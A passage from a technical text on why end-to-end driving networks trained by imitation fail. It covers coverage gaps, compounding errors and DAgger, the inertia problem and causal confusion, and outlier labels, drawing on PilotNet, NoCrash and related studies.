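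Squaring the errors makes the problem more visible, since the six minutes of left bends then account for about a quarter of the total. But the total still doesn't show where the errors are, so it's much better to calculate the error separately for each kind of road. Naumann and colleagues calculated it separately for each manoeuvre. After training on all 8,192 hours, their smaller network's predicted position three seconds ahead was off by an average of 0.91 m overall, 0.88 m for lane keeping and 1.73 m for turns. Turns may also be inherently harder to predict, so the larger error alone doesn't establish a gap in the training data.

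Mirroring the images is an easy extra check for left bends. If the network steers correctly through a mirrored left bend, which looks like a right bend, it can handle that curvature and probably lacks training examples of left bends. The check isn't perfect, because mirroring also puts oncoming traffic on the wrong side.

### Small errors and unfamiliar positions

The network's steering partly determines which situations the car enters. In PilotNet's recordings, the human drivers' distance from the lane centre typically had a standard deviation of 20 cm. If these deviations follow a bell curve, 100 hours of driving include about 16 minutes spent more than 60 cm off centre, but only 23 seconds spent more than 80 cm off. A network that lets the car drift 80 cm therefore has almost no training examples from that position. Its next error is likely to be larger, taking the car to a position that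 is even rarer in the data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound for this compounding of errors. Let a drive have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the network makes a mistake in a situation from the expert's own driving. Then

network's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

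The bound contains T² because a first mistake can affect every later step. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε, and in the worst case that step and every later one have a cost of 1. Summing over all T steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²ε.

If the expert also labels the situations that the network gets itself into, the extra cost can fall to the order of Tε. With ten steps a second and ε = 0.001, the figures are as follows:

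| Length of drive | Steps (T) | T²ε | Tε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 360 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 36,000 | 6 |

A drive can have at most one error per step, so 6,000 steps can't produce 36,000 errors. For any drive longer than 1/ε steps, which is 100 seconds here, the bound is above this maximum and rules nothing out.

Errors in some problems do grow as fast as the bound allows, but a network that corrects small deviations may never come near it. Applying the bound to steering also requires deciding how large an error counts as a mistake, since no network reproduces a human's steering angle exactly.

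### Expert labels for the network's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert drives first, and a network trains on the recording. Then the network drives while the expert supplies the correct steering for each image. A new network trains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 5, a one-minute drive gives 5 × 600 × 0.001 = 3, compared with 360 before. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because its ε is the error in situations that the networks themselves reach, where steering is often harder. If mistakes are irreversible, as they are beside a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage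 disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a track floating in space that karts can fall off. A linear controller steered from images of 25 × 19 pixels. Training it on more laps of human driving didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell after fifteen.

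The experiment separates the effect of coverage from those of design and data quantity unusually well. The controller, its images and the number of laps were the same with both methods, and only the situations in the data differed.

DAgger is awkward in a real car, since a human would have to turn a steering wheel that doesn't steer it. PilotNet's shifted and rotated images and the computed recovery paths in *Lao Siji* supply similar examples without this difficulty.

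### The Husky robot and the Las Vegas car

In PilotNet's first field test, a four-wheeled Husky robot wandered off its path on a bicycle trail near NVIDIA's office. The shifted views in its training data left some headings uncovered, which matters because a vehicle pointing 3° off course moves 5 cm sideways for every metre it travels. To fill the gap, Bojarski and colleagues imitated rotations by moving all the pixels in an image sideways by the same amount.

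The group made the rotated views from the existing recordings, so they improved the coverage without more driving. The training images came from a Ford Focus, while the Husky steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds, so the group had to work out by trial how to convert the network's steering commands. These differences may also have contributed to the drift, but they can't have been enough to cause it by themselves, because they were still there when the robot began to stay on the path.

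The Las Vegas demonstration was for the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show, on a course with paved, gravel and grass surfaces. The training data had been collected in rainy weather, and the car drove worse in sunshine. Then, shortly before the show, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car no longer stayed in its lanes. The network had presumably been using the surroundings to steer, and few engineers would have thought to include trackside fencing among the conditions the training data should cover.

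The group quickly recorded more data on site, with different light and different objects along the edge, and retrained the network. The car then drove well throughout the show, with hundreds of passengers. This is good evidence that the missing data were the problem. It doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the fencing, because the retraining covered both. The network may also have just memorised the new surroundings. A drive past fencing that wasn't in the training data would have shown whether it had.

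### Driving at an untrained speed

Roosild (2022), in *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, used a toy car on a 17 m indoor track to test a gap in the speeds covered by training data. Some networks trained on about 20,000 images recorded at 0.7 m/s, others on about as many recorded at 1.1 m/s. Every network then drove 20 laps at each speed, and Roosild counted how often the car hit a wall and couldn't continue.

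| Network's input | Training speed | Failures at 0.7 m/s | Failures at 1.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.7 m/s | 0 | 10 |
| One image | 1.1 m/s | 16 | 2 |
| Three successive images | 0.7 m/s | 0 | 20 |
| Three successive images | 1.1 m/s | 19 | 8 |

An open-loop test would have missed much of this. The average steering error of the one-image network trained at the higher speed rose only slightly, from 0.0237 on fast recordings to 0.0266 on slow ones, while its failures rose from 2 to 16.

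In *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024) argue that the same image requires different steering at different speeds. Commands take time to have an effect, so a fast car has to start turning earlier. Consistent with this, networks that steered from a single image and were trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall. Those trained on fast driving turned too early at low speed and hit the inner corner.

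The data collection method complicates this explanation, however. Human steering was rough, especially at the higher speed, so the researchers recorded the commands of a "teacher" network instead. The teacher received one image and no speed input, so it must have given the same command for identical images at both speeds. The two datasets therefore probably differed mainly in the positions and headings the car reached, unless motion blur or a recording lag revealed the speed. What looked like a gap in the speeds covered by the training data may have been partly a gap in the positions covered.

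The teacher had the same structure as the one-image networks and could drive at both speeds after training on several. This points to the narrow training data, not the design, as the cause. The exact counts are less certain because only one network drove in each condition.

### Distance to the nearest training scenes

One test for a gap is to measure how far the failing scene is from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because a shadow can change thousands of them without affecting the steering. Engineers more often compare the network's internal values. If z is the list of values for a new scene, m their average over a group of training scenes and S their covariance, which describes how the values vary together, the Mahalanobis distance d is

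d² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

For a single value, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. Roosild applied d to 256 internal values of the three-image networks. He grouped the values from familiar driving into three clusters and measured each new input's distance from the nearest cluster centre. This distance separated inputs at the familiar speed from those at the unfamiliar speed almost perfectly.

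A large distance shows that a scene is unusual for the network, but not that this caused the failure. A new billboard, for example, can increase the distance without affecting the steering. The distance can also be small for an unusual scene, because a network that never learned to respond to some feature of the road may have nearly the same internal values with and without it.

An engineer should measure how far the scene is from the nearest training scenes at the first wrong output, before the car's drift makes the view unusual, and compare that distance with those in successful drives. If the car often steers correctly in equally distant scenes, a gap in the training data is a less likely explanation. Looking at the nearest training scenes also helps. If many of them match closely and have correct labels, the network's design is a more likely cause. If close matches have conflicting steering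 labels, the network may lack an input it needs, or the labels may be wrong.

### Disagreement among networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data with different seeds and compare their outputs. Suppose a sharp left bend requires a curvature of 0.020, and five networks output 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.020. Their standard deviation is about 0.005. If the standard deviation on straight roads is only 0.0003, the training data probably don't determine the right output for the bend.

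Lack of data isn't the only source of uncertainty, since human drivers also take the same bend in different ways. Some networks output both an expected steering value and a variance, and for a group of these

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their expected values

The usual interpretation, that the first term measures noise in the driving and the second measures lack of data, is useful but too simple. The second term, which measures disagreement between the networks, depends on the noise as well as on the amount of data. If each network learns from its own n examples of a bend, and the drivers' steering has a standard deviation of 0.002, the networks' estimates typically differ by about 0.002/√n, which is 0.001 with 4 examples and 0.0001 with 400. If all the networks train on the same four examples, they may fit them in the same way and hardly disagree. The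 first term is also a guess in a scene without any training data.

Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. At the fork in the previous section, every network trained on mean squared error would steer close to the middle and towards the barrier. Five networks trained almost entirely on straight roads may likewise all steer too little on a sharp bend. Low disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the data are sufficient, though high disagreement is still a good reason to collect more. Adding recordings of the scene and training again is a more reliable check. Disagreement that comes from a lack of data should shrink, while the noise estimate should settle at the real variation in the drivers' steering.

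### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a network's error, or its mean distance between failures, against the amount of training data. If the curve is still improving steeply, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it's flat, the network may be too small, the new data may repeat the old, or some labels may be wrong. Some networks that copy past behaviour fail more often as the training data grow.

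As the previous section described, PilotNet's flat curves often came from corrupt data rather than from a network that was too small. To catch such data early, the group adds new recordings in small batches and trains a preliminary network after each one. If performance falls, they examine that batch. Their closest example of repetitive data is the Husky, because more recordings of well-aligned driving would have added very few views from a vehicle pointing the wrong way.

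Naumann and colleagues measured how error changed as the training data grew from 16 hours to 8,192. Doubling the data from 4,096 hours reduced the average error three seconds ahead by less than 3%. They estimated that reducing it by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and by a further 5% about 273,000. But when they roughly doubled the size of the image-processing part, the network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours, which suggests that much of the apparent shortage of data arose because that part was too small.

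By contrast, in closed-loop tests on two simulated highways with little traffic, the mean distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and stayed at about 1 km. Enlarging the planning part didn't help, nor did making the training images look more like the simulator's. Lane keeping was the main challenge on these highways, and the data covered it thoroughly, at 91.8% of the recordings. Naumann and colleagues partly blame the lack of recovery examples, which would be a gap in the positions and headings covered by the data. This is plausible, but they had only proposed adding such examples, and the simulator's appearance could also have contributed.

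*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar plateau in networks that receive maps and the positions of other vehicles, so poor images can't explain the plateau there. Its behaviour-cloning networks improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. Networks that learned by practising in a simulator collided and left the road much less often, though they were trained on at most 10,000 scenes. This fits the idea that recordings lack the situations that follow a network's own mistakes, but the networks that practised also had a training goal other than imitation, which could explain some of the difference.

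A single curve for all driving can also be flat because most of it has stopped improving, even if rare situations would still benefit. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore estimate a separate curve for each kind of data. Small trial runs give the expected gain from n added clips as

gain = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the largest possible gain and τ determines how quickly it is used up. Their method, MOSAIC, repeatedly adds a clip of whichever kind promises the largest next gain.

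Suppose straight roads have a = 2 points and τ = 1,000 clips, while sharp bends have a = 3 and τ = 300. The first clip adds about 0.002 points on a straight road and 0.010 on a bend, so the method would choose about 480 clips of bends before any of straight road. In tests that treated four cities as the kinds of data, MOSAIC matched the score from training on the full dataset while using 42% fewer clips. The method assumes that the gains from different kinds of data add up, which can't be exactly right if networks combine what they learn.

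### Adding targeted data

The most direct way to test for a suspected gap is to fill it. An engineer trains one group of networks with extra scenes of the suspected kind, and another with an equal amount of unrelated driving. Both groups need the same number of training steps and several random seeds. If failures become rarer only with the targeted scenes, a gap is the likely cause. If both groups improve equally, the benefit probably comes from more data or longer training. If neither group improves, the engineer may have chosen the wrong condition, or the fault may be in the design or the labels.

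In the invented dataset, this would mean adding an hour of sharp left bends to one copy and an hour of straight road to another. A third copy could repeat the existing six minutes of left bends eleven times. If the third copy worked as well as the first, the problem would be training settings that gave the existing left bends too little weight, rather than a gap in the data.

Zheng and colleagues ran much of this test with a fixed total of 2 million examples. They chose two types of scenario that their network handled badly, both involving moves between main roads and side roads. Increasing one type from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the average path error on that type by about a third, from 0.788 to 0.529. Increasing the other from 643 to 2,569 cut its error by about a quarter.

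Their curve for data in general implies that cutting the average error by a third would require about eight times as much data, or roughly 14 million more examples instead of 17,000. The comparison is rough because the curve covers all driving together, but the difference is huge. The main weakness is that the test was open-loop, and the researchers found that closed-loop scores did not follow their open-loop curve.

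*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing extra training data for a planner. When the extra data were random duplicates of training scenes, the planner's predicted paths led to a collision in 0.35% of cases. Generating new video reduced this to 0.31%, and matching the extra data to earlier failures reduced it to 0.29%. Doing both reduced it to 0.19%, a larger drop than the two separate reductions combined. The planner apparently needed scenes that were both relevant and new. These results are also open-loop, and the collision rates are so low that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

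*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports a closed-loop test of further training on generated videos of rare events. The average score on 53 such events in the AlpaSim simulator rose from 0.534 to 0.748, compared with 0.764 after training on real multi-camera recordings. Generated scenes therefore seem to be a workable substitute for real ones, but showing that the rare events themselves caused the gain would require a comparison with training on the same amount of ordinary driving.

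Developers already use generated data in this targeted way. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes adding 158,800 generated scenes to about 240,000 existing ones to fill a gap in turning. About 96,400 of the new scenes showed right turns, 60,600 showed left turns, and only 1,800 showed the car going straight.

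## Networks that copy past behaviour, a failure blamed on both design and data

Drivers rarely change their actions from one tenth of a second to the next. A network that receives the car's speed or past steering can therefore predict a driver's next action well by repeating the last one. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the correct label is to stay still, so a network that stays still whenever the speed is zero has almost no error on the recording. In closed loop, where the network controls the car, it never drives off, because standing still keeps the speed at zero.

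Steering errors can persist in the same way. Ten times a second, a network might output 99% of its previous curvature plus 1% of the curvature the road requires. It would nearly always be right on recordings, where the previous value comes from a human. When the network drives, the previous value is its own, so an error shrinks by only 1% per step and 82% of it remains after two seconds. At 20 m/s, a constant curvature error of 0.001 per metre carries a car to the lane boundary in about two seconds.

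### The NoCrash experiments

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, named the stationary version of this failure the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA. A program drove for over 400 hours in a town with 2.9 km of road, and the group kept 100 hours. The network received one camera image, the speed and a route command. The benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 trips in an empty town, 25 in regular traffic and 25 in dense traffic. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision.

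The group trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving data, using four random seeds for each amount. Ten hours gave the best results on most tasks, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds.

The harm was large but uneven. These are the results for the empty-town task:

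| Test conditions | Trips completed, 10 h / 100 h | Trips out of time, 10 h / 100 h |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97% / 96% | 1% / 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% / 72% | 13% / 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% / 55% | 4% / 42% |

The extra recordings did serious harm only when the town and the weather were both new. In those conditions the 100-hour network ran 78% of red lights and the 10-hour network 64%, so stopping at more red lights doesn't explain the standing still. The figures average three runs of the benchmark, apparently with one network for each amount of data, so part of the difference could come from the random seed.

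The random seed strongly affected the results. The group trained the same network 12 times and reported variation in its success rate of up to 42%, in dense traffic. Starting the image-processing layers from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cut the variation from 23% to 4% in the empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. The group calls these figures variances but treats them as changes in the success rate, so their exact meaning is unclear. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason.

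Pre-training also complicates the finding about data. Among networks without pre-training, those trained on 100 hours of data had the highest success rates, but pre-trained networks did better with less data. With or without pre-training, standing still became more common as the amount of data increased.

To reduce the problem, the group also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This makes the image-processing layers represent visible reasons for going fast or slowly, such as a clear road or a traffic light, so the network depends less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The recordings were the same, so the gain suggests that the network's design contributed to the failure.

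The recordings also had a gap. The group disturbed the driving program's steering to create examples of recovery, but the paper does not describe disturbing its throttle or brakes. The data therefore included examples of a car returning to its line, but probably very few of a car driving off after stopping for no reason.

### A correlate mistaken for a cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain such failures with an example about a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If someone covers the light, the same network has to learn from the pedestrians ahead. The general argument has four steps:

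1. Past states and actions affect what the network receives now, so some inputs predict the driver's next action without influencing it.
2. Training reduces prediction error, and these inputs reduce it just as well as the ones the driver responds to.
3. Once the network drives, its own actions produce the misleading inputs, which stop predicting the right action. The real causes still predict it.
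4. A network that relies on the misleading inputs therefore drives badly, and giving it more information can make it worse.

The researchers tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs in five simulated tasks: Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; a one-legged hopping robot; and three Atari games. In the games, they drew a symbol for the previous action onto the image. The comparison networks had the same structure and learned from the same demonstrations, but did not receive the previous action.

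All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the game score.

De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that also received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better, but drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. The number of interventions varied widely, but the direction of the difference fits de Haan and colleagues' argument.

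In Mountain Car, the researchers tried to identify the misleading input from the recordings alone. Given the previous state and action, the two real causes provided 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the next action, and the misleading input provided 0.027. Telling the misleading input from the real causes therefore required an experiment.

The researchers' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then choose the subset through trial runs or by asking an expert. In Mountain Car and with the hopping robot, tens of trial runs brought performance close to that of networks without the extra input. But the method needs each input to describe a separate aspect of the scene, which camera pixels don't do, and the researchers didn't test it on driving.

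### Limited data, an inadequate model class and feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that extra inputs can cause trouble but reject the causal explanation. They point out that the supposed confounder in these experiments, the previous state and action, is fully observed. If nothing relevant is hidden, the recordings show the same link between state and action that a controlled experiment would find. A network that can represent the expert's behaviour would then learn it despite the extra input, if trained on unlimited recordings of every situation.

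On this view, a failure means that there is too little training data or that the model class (the set of behaviours the network can represent) doesn't include the expert's behaviour. Either problem leaves some prediction error. Feedback then increases this error, because a wrong action becomes part of the next input.

Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with stronger training and different networks, and report that plain behaviour cloning gave reasonable results. In Mountain Car it scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, while the expert scored −99.6. For a simulated two-legged walker, adding the previous action lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451, but the scores varied so much that the drop could be due to chance. These results seriously weaken the claim that extra inputs are harmful in themselves. They are much weaker evidence about driving from camera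 images, because the networks received a complete description of a simple system.

The researchers also concede that if something relevant is hidden, the causal explanation is right and even unlimited data won't help. Relevant things are often hidden in driving, as with the road users that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, distinguish visible distractions from causes the network can't observe. A brake light is a visible distraction, and covering it solves the problem. But if a human driver brakes on hearing a horn, a network with only cameras doesn't receive that information, and removing inputs can't supply it. Part of the dispute is about terminology, because *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) mathematically represents even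 the visible kind as a hidden confounder.

### The three regimes

According to Spencer and colleagues, the difficulty of a task depends on whether the model class can express the expert's behaviour and whether the expert visited the states that the network will reach. They distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the model class can express the expert's behaviour. With enough data the error approaches zero, and plain behaviour cloning works.
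- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the model class can't quite express it, so some error remains, but the expert visited every state that the network reaches, at least occasionally.
- In the hard regime, the model class can't express it and the expert never visited some of those states. Avoiding the worst case then requires new labels from the expert, as in DAgger.

For behaviour cloning in the Goldilocks regime, they prove that

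network's cost ≤ expert's cost + min(TCuε, T²ε)

T, ε and u have the same meanings as in the bounds for DAgger, and C limits how many times more often the network visits any state than the expert did. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, C = 10 and u = 1, the first term is 10 and the second is 1,000. The smaller one applies, so the network makes at most about 10 extra mistakes in 1,000 steps. If the network reaches a state the expert never visited, C is infinite and the limit rises to 1,000, which would allow a mistake at every step. If the expert labelled the situations the network itself reaches, the limit would be about uTε = 1.

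The inertia problem can make C very large, so a recording can include a state and still offer almost no protection. If the expert stands still on a clear road in one frame out of 100,000 and the network does so in four out of ten, C is at least 40,000. The first term is then also at least 40,000, and the limit is again 1,000.

Later theory supports the idea that the model class matters. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses a common form of behaviour cloning when no model in the class can reproduce the expert's behaviour. The learned model's error, relative to that of the best model in the class, can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) notes that guarantees that don't worsen with length assume the class contains a model that can reproduce the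 expert's behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

| Change | If the network mistakes a correlate for a cause | If the data or the model class are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the speed or past actions | Driving improves, even if open-loop error rises | Driving may improve because this weakens the feedback, but an adequate network with enough data wouldn't need it |
| Add more of the same recordings | Little improvement while the misleading correlation remains | Improvement if the network can represent the expert's behaviour, otherwise a lasting error |
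| Add recovery examples | Improvement, because they break the correlation | Improvement, because they cover states the network reaches |

Removing the input and adding recovery examples can help under either explanation, so success with them doesn't settle the dispute. Training on more of the same recordings is a more informative test, preferably with a larger network as well. In NoCrash, the network kept the car stationary more often when trained on more recordings, which is hard to explain by a simple shortage of data. But the model class may still be inadequate, since one image often can't show why the driving program acted as it did. The extra hours also came from the same 2.9 km of road, so they added little variety.

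The inertia problem therefore fits two definitions used for other failures, design fault and coverage gap. It resembles a design fault because more recordings of the same kind didn't remove it, and a coverage gap because the recordings didn't include cars that had wrongly stopped. An engineer can treat both as causes and test both repairs without deciding who is right about causality.

A hidden cause needs a different repair. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with only one route choice, so errors have no time to accumulate. In training conditions, two imitating policies scored 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, a gap small enough to be mistaken for noise. When the hidden influence changes after training, the learned link between observation and action becomes wrong. Giving some recordings more weight can't correct it, because the link is wrong in all of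 them.

### Evidence from robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with robot arms show how much copying depends on the design. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained a small network to predict each action from the one before. They did this once for expert demonstrations and once for the robot's own runs, then calculated

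action predictability ratio = error on expert demonstrations / error on the robot's runs

A ratio above 1 means the robot's actions are more repetitive than the expert's. In three simulated tasks, networks that output a single answer scored above 1. Diffusion networks scored far below 1, so they made too little use of past actions. The ratio would be easy to calculate for steering, but the human and the network would have to drive the same roads, because a straight road makes any driver predictable.

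To strengthen the link with the past, Torne and colleagues trained diffusion networks to predict past actions along with future ones, and success rates roughly tripled. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found this doesn't always help. In its tests, some of the benefit came from first training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it.

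In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that freezing made things considerably worse, and they blame the data. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They also trained the network to output that number. Its accuracy at doing so improved on new demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the robot's own runs, and successful attempts fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the bottleneck is how much of the range of possible histories the data covers, because a robot that makes mistakes produces histories that no demonstration contains.

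This is strong evidence that coverage matters, but other results in the paper show that design matters too. When the network predicted 50 actions at a time instead of 10, it kept track of the count much better on its own runs, with no new data. The method that Mark and colleagues recommend also leaves the recordings unchanged, but gives the network only a few key moments, such as each press of a button. Many different histories then produce nearly the same input, so this change can close a gap in the data. On real robots, the method's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative.

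Removing the history entirely isn't always possible. *Workspace Models* (2026) uses a toy task in which the goal appears only once, at a random moment, so a network without memory can't solve it. A driving network similarly needs memory to follow a speed limit after the car has passed the sign.

### A shortcut that solves the training task exactly

In Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, copying is an exact solution of the training task. A small module learns to correct a robot model whose weights stay fixed. If the model proposes action b and a human operator takes over with action h, the module's training label is h − b. A module that receives b as an input can output f − b, where f is its own estimate of the operator's action. The robot then executes

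b + (f − b) = f

and the original model's proposal has disappeared. Guo and colleagues prove that training such a module is equivalent to training a new network from scratch on the same inputs, however many examples it gets. In a small simulated test, the original model placed a pad correctly in 57.5% of attempts. Adding the module raised this to 95% if the module didn't receive b, but lowered it to 40% if it did.

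The researchers present this as a form of causal confusion that no amount of data removes. More data would not remove the shortcut, but it might prevent the harm, because a large enough module with enough examples could learn the operator's behaviour from scratch and perform well. The failure also required a small module and few examples, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues argue.

The same algebra would explain why PilotNetΔ lost its advantage when Maaß gave it the current steering angle as an input. The network could subtract that angle from its output and reproduce a fixed link between image and steering.

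### Copying in current driving models

Larger driving models still have this problem. VAD, one of the older models on Bench2Drive, mixes the car's own motion into its internal view of the surroundings at an early stage. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) identifies this as a main reason why the model relies too much on the car's motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can achieve competitive driving scores using only the car's own state and navigation instructions. Asking a model to explain itself is a poor check, because in CausalDriveBench, a benchmark cited in the same paper, correct answers about causes in a scene did not correlate with accurate path prediction.

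An engineer can check this directly by changing the suspected input while keeping the camera image the same. If a stationary car on a clear road drives off once its speed input is changed from zero to 3 m/s, the speed input was helping to hold it there. For steering, the engineer can replace the past steering angles with those from a slightly different path and see whether the output follows the road or the false angles. The replacement values should often occur with similar images, because an impossible combination could cause errors in a sound network too.

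## Outliers in the training data and on the road

A network learns a habit of copying from thousands of ordinary recordings, but a few odd cases can also make it steer wrongly. Engineers use the word "outlier" for three kinds of cases. A wrong sample has a bad label, a broken image, or a steering value recorded at a different moment from its image. A rare correct sample, such as a driver swerving around a fallen branch, is accurate but unlike the rest of the data. A novel input is a scene on the road that is unfamiliar to the network.

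Wrong samples should be corrected or deleted, but rare correct samples should be kept, because deleting one may leave the network with no example of that situation. Automatic filters easily confuse the two, since both look unusual.

In *CUPID* (2025), Agia, Sinha and colleagues trained a robot arm to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and one third picked it up and put it down. They then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but didn't change how the bin looked. The network always slid the bin and always failed. A filter that favoured consistent demonstrations didn't help, because it rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as poor, and networks trained on the filtered data still slid the bin.

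Records of failure can be just as valuable. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) studied a small driving program that learned mostly by trial and error in CARLA, with some help from a teacher program. It reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they replayed the last stage of its training without the collisions, road departures and other hazardous moments, it did not reach the goal from any starting position.

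A novel input may be a one-off or the first visible sign of a coverage gap. Which it is depends on how often the fleet meets scenes of that kind, not on how strange each one looks. Suppose a car meets a large object across its lane, such as a lorry lying across two lanes, once every 200,000 km. A fleet that drives 10 million km a year then meets 50 such objects a year, and if the training data contain none, there is a coverage gap.

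### How a few labels can move a network

Suppose a network has to give a single steering angle y for ten recordings of the same scene. Nine have the label 0° and one has the wrong label 30°. The total squared error is

9y² + (y − 30)²

Suppose a network is trained to minimize squared error on ten near-identical images of a straight road, nine labelled 0° and one wrongly labelled 30°. If it outputs the same angle y, in degrees, for all ten, the total error is 9y² + (y − 30)². This is smallest where 18y + 2(y − 30) = 0, which gives y = 3°. Turning the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase by 3° makes it follow a bend with a radius of about 50 m, so one wrong label in ten would send the car off a straight road.

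The total absolute error is 9|y| + |y − 30|, which is smallest at 0°. Moving from 0° to 1° adds 9 to the error on the correct labels and takes only 1 off the error on the wrong one. Doubling the wrong label to 60° would double the squared-error answer to 6° but leave the absolute-error answer at 0°. However, absolute error also ignores a rare correct label. If one driver in ten really had to steer 30° for a reason the image doesn't show, the network would still learn to steer 0°.

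The analogy with a large network fails when the images differ, because the network can output different angles for different images. With enough weights, it can memorise a wrong label for one image and still steer almost normally everywhere else. A huge dataset doesn't necessarily dilute wrong labels, though. If 50 of the 60 images of one off-ramp have wrong labels, millions of correct images of other roads may do little to help at that ramp. The share of wrong labels among similar scenes therefore matters more than their share of the whole dataset.

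Some label errors affect a whole recording without making any sample look odd, so a search for outliers would miss them. Suppose each image is paired with the steering from 0.2 seconds earlier, when a car travelling at 20 m/s was 4 m further back. The labels are still right on a steady bend, but where the road's curvature rises from 0 to 0.01 per metre over 40 m, every label is too small by 0.001 per metre. A network that learned these labels would let the car drift about 0.8 m if nothing corrected it. Comparing the steering with the car's measured path at several time shifts would probably reveal the error.

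### PilotNet's "bad apples"

Bojarski and colleagues traced the jitter in PilotNet's path to wrong labels. The test car still drove reasonably well because a car responds too slowly to follow such rapid changes, but overall performance suffered. After the researchers removed the bad labels, the path became steadier and the performance measures improved.

This is a swap test on the data, and its result is fairly convincing. But the account includes no figures and no comparison with a network trained after removing an equal number of good samples. It also leaves out how the wrong labels caused jitter. One plausible explanation is that nearly identical frames had different labels, so tiny changes in the image changed the network's output.

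The group's data-cleaning tool is named after the saying that one bad apple spoils the whole barrel. A trained PilotNet processes newly labelled recordings, and the tool flags places where PilotNet's path differs greatly from the label. The most experienced labellers check these places and relabel the bad ones. This check is essential because the network's path also differs from correct labels in rare scenes that it handles badly, and deleting every flagged place would remove the most needed training examples.

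The method can't detect mistakes that labellers make consistently. If they make the same mistake at every off-ramp, a network trained on their labels will make it too, and the tool will flag nothing. Having a second group label a random sample of recordings would be a useful extra check.

### Training error above test error in a student racing car

A network normally makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones. In *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula Racecar* (2017), an MIT student found the opposite and concluded that the training data contained outliers.

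The data came from 28 minutes of driving around a 400 m track marked out with cones. They consisted of 12,097 images with steering values scaled to between −90 and 90. The student randomly assigned 60% of them to training, 20% to validation (used for choosing settings) and 20% to testing. Three networks had these average errors:

| Network | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 6.31 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
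| 6 layers | 5.74 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 7 layers | 6.78 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

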